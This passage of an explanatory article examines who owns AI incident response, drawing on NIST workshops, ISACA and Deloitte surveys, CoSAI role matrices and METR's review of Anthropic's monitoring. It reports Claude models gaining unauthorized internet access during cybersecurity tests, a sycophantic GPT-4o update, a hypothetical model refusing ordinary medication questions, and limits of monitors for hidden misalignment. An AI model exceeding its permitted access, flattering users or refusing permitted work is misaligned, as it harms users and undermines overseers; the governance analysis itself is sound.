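Drift falls under functionality and attacks fall under security, so someone who notices a change in behavior has to guess the cause before choosing a category. The report acknowledges that the categories overlap. The printer maker's bad link would fall under at least four of them, since it was a wrong answer, an attack, a source of complaints and possibly a legal matter. A company that assigned each category to a different team could easily recreate the gap between teams.

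Participants asked who should do the monitoring, who is responsible for remediating incidents, and who can act on what the monitoring finds. One asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" Another was unclear on what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly. The report lists these questions without answering them.

NIST AI 800-4 collects expert views and doesn't measure practice, so it can't show how many companies have put someone in charge of a model's behavior. NIST didn't record the workshops, and the quotations come from notes. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, though they could choose more than one role. The workshops took place more than a year and a half ago, and some companies have probably settled these questions since.

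### Surveys of who is in charge

For its 2026 AI Pulse Poll, ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security specialists, surveyed more than 3,400 people working in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. When asked who would bear ultimate responsibility for AI, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the chief information security officer (CISO), while 20% didn't know. ISACA's preview of the results doesn't break down the other 21%.

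In the same poll, 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident. Another 32% believed they could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. Only 43% were fairly or completely confident that their organization could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators.

These are percentages of people, not companies. Suppose a SOC manager knows how to stop a model in ten minutes, but the company's auditor and privacy officer have never asked. Two of the three would answer "don't know", although the company is well prepared. The 56% may therefore overstate how many companies lack an answer. The 32% could be too optimistic, because those respondents stated a belief and the poll didn't time anyone. With 3,400 answers, random sampling error would be less than two percentage points, so who chose to respond matters much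 more.

Deloitte's 2026 Global Technology Leadership Study surveyed a more senior group, 662 technology leaders at organizations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. They answered between December 2025 and February 2026. Deloitte found that decisions about AI involve business units, technology leaders and governance councils, but it does not break down who is ultimately responsible. It reports that only 49% of the organizations had a CISO. If 49% of ISACA's respondents also worked at organizations with a CISO, the 13% who named the CISO would be about a quarter of those who had one.

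A company can name an executive responsible for its AI without deciding who may stop an agent at night. This may explain why at least 59% of ISACA's respondents could say who was responsible, while only 21% of organizations in another survey cited by Deloitte reported mature governance of AI agents. Executives may also be responsible for models that nobody has listed, since many respondents to the Pentera survey said limited knowledge of where their companies used AI was a barrier.

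ISACA and Deloitte, like Pentera, could benefit from a finding that companies are unprepared, because ISACA sells training and certificates and Deloitte sells advice on managing AI.

### CoSAI's two role matrices

A team can settle responsibility in advance with a RACI matrix, a table that marks each role as responsible, accountable, consulted or informed for each task. The responsible person does the work, and the accountable person has the final say. CoSAI's incident response framework contains two of these matrices, and the one for incidents has four roles: an incident commander, an AI or machine learning engineer, legal and compliance staff, and communications staff.

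| Activity | Accountable | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Incident commander | Engineer |
| Investigate the technical cause | Engineer | Engineer |
| Take the model offline | Incident commander | Engineer |
| Communicate with outsiders | Legal and compliance | Communications |
| Write the post-mortem | Incident commander | Engineer |

It makes sense to give one person the final say over taking a model offline, because a shutdown affects customers the engineer may know little about. But the matrix also calls for consulting the legal team, which could take hours on a Sunday night. A company could let the commander stop the model first and consult the legal team afterwards.

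The engineer conducts the investigation and is accountable for it. This makes sense for a faulty update, but less sense if the engineer's own change caused the problem or an insider is suspected. After an incident like the unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, someone outside the team that has access to the prompt should lead the investigation.

CoSAI's other matrix covers writing and maintaining playbooks. Its six roles are security architects, SOC operations, IT operations, service architects, developers and product managers. Machine learning engineers are not listed, although "developers" might include them. Developers are only consulted about the steps in a playbook and informed when the SOC connects the playbook to its automation software. So the engineer who has to take a model offline under the first matrix may be following instructions that no machine learning engineer helped write.

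Three of this matrix's eight tasks lack an essential role. Nobody is accountable for connecting playbooks to the SOC's automation software or for applying digital signatures, and nobody is responsible for withdrawing old versions. Product managers have the final say over how severe an incident is. They know what an outage would cost, but they also have a reason to rate incidents as minor.

No role appears in both matrices, so a company can't tell from them whether the incident commander comes from the SOC, the product team or somewhere else. The sample playbooks add to the confusion because they alert different teams, and the one for poisoned training data alerts none. The playbook for prompt injection alerts the SOC, the one for poisoned memory alerts an "AI Security Response Team", the one for poisoned document tags alerts a "Metadata Curation Team", and the one for trigger attacks on agents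 alerts an "Agent Security Response Team".

CoSAI presents the incident matrix as an example and tells organizations to adapt it. An organization that combined both matrices into one and named a person and a deputy for each role would find most of these gaps before an incident.

### Between the provider and the customer

CoSAI also divides duties between providers and consumers. Providers, which include model developers, agent developers and API hosts, are responsible for the model's robustness and safety alignment, standard guardrails and the servers. Consumers, meaning application developers and the organizations that use their products, manage prompts and context, filter content within the application, monitor compliance and detect incidents.

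This division of responsibility works well when the cause is obvious. If an employee pastes a bad instruction into the system prompt, the consumer has to fix it, and if an intruder reaches the servers that hold the weights, the provider is responsible.

Responsibility for drift is harder to assign. Suppose a provider's safety update makes a model refuse more questions about medication, and a pharmacy's assistant stops answering customers. Both companies have met their duties under the framework, the provider by improving safety alignment and the pharmacy by detecting the incident. But the assistant still doesn't work, and the pharmacy can't change the model's weights.

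Detection also falls to the party that knows less about the model. A contract can narrow this gap by requiring the provider to announce updates and keep the old version available for a fixed period. A small customer may have little power to negotiate these terms. In Deloitte's survey, 63% of technology leaders said their reliance on vendors had grown over the past year.

Many companies are also both providers and consumers. The printer maker hosts open weights and has built an agent, so it is a provider under CoSAI's definition, but it is a consumer of the overflow service. It should list the parts of its system and record who can change each one, because the label "provider" or "consumer" doesn't show this.

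### Three ways to assign ownership

A company can assign model incidents to the SOC, to a separate AI response team, or to the product owner with security staff on call. None of the surveys above compares the results of these arrangements, so a company has to judge them by their likely strengths and by individual cases.

A SOC often has night staff, rules for preserving evidence and access to logs from the rest of the company, all of which help it handle a stolen access key or an unauthorized prompt edit. But its analysts may not know how to replay a request or test a suspected trigger, and many SOCs already leave alerts uninvestigated. Analysts are also likely to close a case once they rule out an attacker, even if the model is still giving bad answers.

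Some incidents need both security and alignment expertise from the start. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was misconfigured and connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to an operational security failure and to two problems in the models' behavior, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A security team working alone could have fixed the network setting without addressing the models' behavior, and an alignment team could have retrained the models without fixing the test environment.

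A separate AI response team can include both security analysts and machine learning engineers, so it can accept a case before knowing the cause. OpenAI's investigation of complaints about Codex worked somewhat like this, since one team looked into causes that different groups might otherwise have investigated.

The main drawback is cost. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, without counting cover for holidays and illness. That staffing is reasonable for a company with hundreds of models but hard to justify for one support assistant. The people may also be hard to find, as participants in the NIST workshops pointed out. A smaller company could form the team from existing staff who take turns on call.

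The product owner usually knows what normal answers look like, what changed last week and how much harm a shutdown would do. Deloitte recommends a version of this arrangement, with a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner for each important use of AI, and one person ultimately accountable for the outcome. The CISO would help set the controls and escalation rules without becoming the owner by default.

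Product owners have a reason to keep the product running, and they may trust favorable user data over testers' doubts, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. A deployer needs a rule that allows it to withdraw a model for behavioral problems even when the metrics are good.

I think most deployers should make the product owner responsible for the model's behavior and let the security operations center (SOC) pause the model without the owner's permission. The owner keeps every complaint until another team accepts it, so a clean login record isn't enough to close a case. A paused model returns to service only after it passes tests that the owner and the SOC agreed on in advance. Larger companies can add a response team for cases the owner can't explain. The SOC will sometimes pause a healthy model, so the company should prepare a fallback and start by pausing the riskiest tools.

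A named owner still needs a way to stop the model, as OpenAI found in September 2026 when its automatic shutdown failed. CoSAI recommends quarterly discussion exercises, along with practical drills that measure response times. In a useful drill, staff would halt the real service or an exact copy and measure the time from the first complaint to the shutdown. This would also show those who answered "don't know" in ISACA's poll how long a shutdown takes.

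### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Customers usually have to rely on a provider's own account of how well it monitors its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, a redacted version of an internal assessment published in August 2026, argues that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that serious unknown misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if it existed. It also argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which presumably includes planted backdoors, is low. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of the models with automated checks, some of which run after the fact and some of which can block an action.

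Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, an organization that assesses risks from advanced AI, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. As models become more capable, that reason weakens and safety depends more on monitoring.

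The reviewers called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. A reassuring result from such methods is weak evidence, like a clean result from a poor backdoor scanner.

Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the published version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the public version, notes that the monitoring doesn't cover all use of agents and that people review about 50 cases a week. The post also points to an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks, which Anthropic had not noticed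 earlier.

METR's reviewers also had limited access. They worked only from the internal version of the assessment, so they judged Anthropic's account of its monitors but did not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's prepublication review.

Preparing for an outside review can itself expose missed incidents. Anthropic found its first three unauthorized-access incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the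 9.2 million it flagged. It found no other cases as serious. The second scan was far broader, but it relied on Claude to judge the behavior of Claude models, so the reviewer could share the blind spots of the models it reviewed.

METR had better access for a later review on a different subject, the risks from AI systems that speed up AI research. For the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data and let METR disclose whether anything had been redacted. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

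METR's greater access didn't always give the public more evidence. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, but readers have to trust its interpretation of that evidence.

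Some critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) replies that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

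METR publicly criticized Anthropic's methods in the October review, which is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can only recommend that Anthropic fix its monitoring, while a bank regulator can order a bank to fix a weakness. A customer choosing a provider can still ask whether outsiders have reviewed its monitoring, whether they tested the monitors or only read about them, and who could remove findings from the published review.
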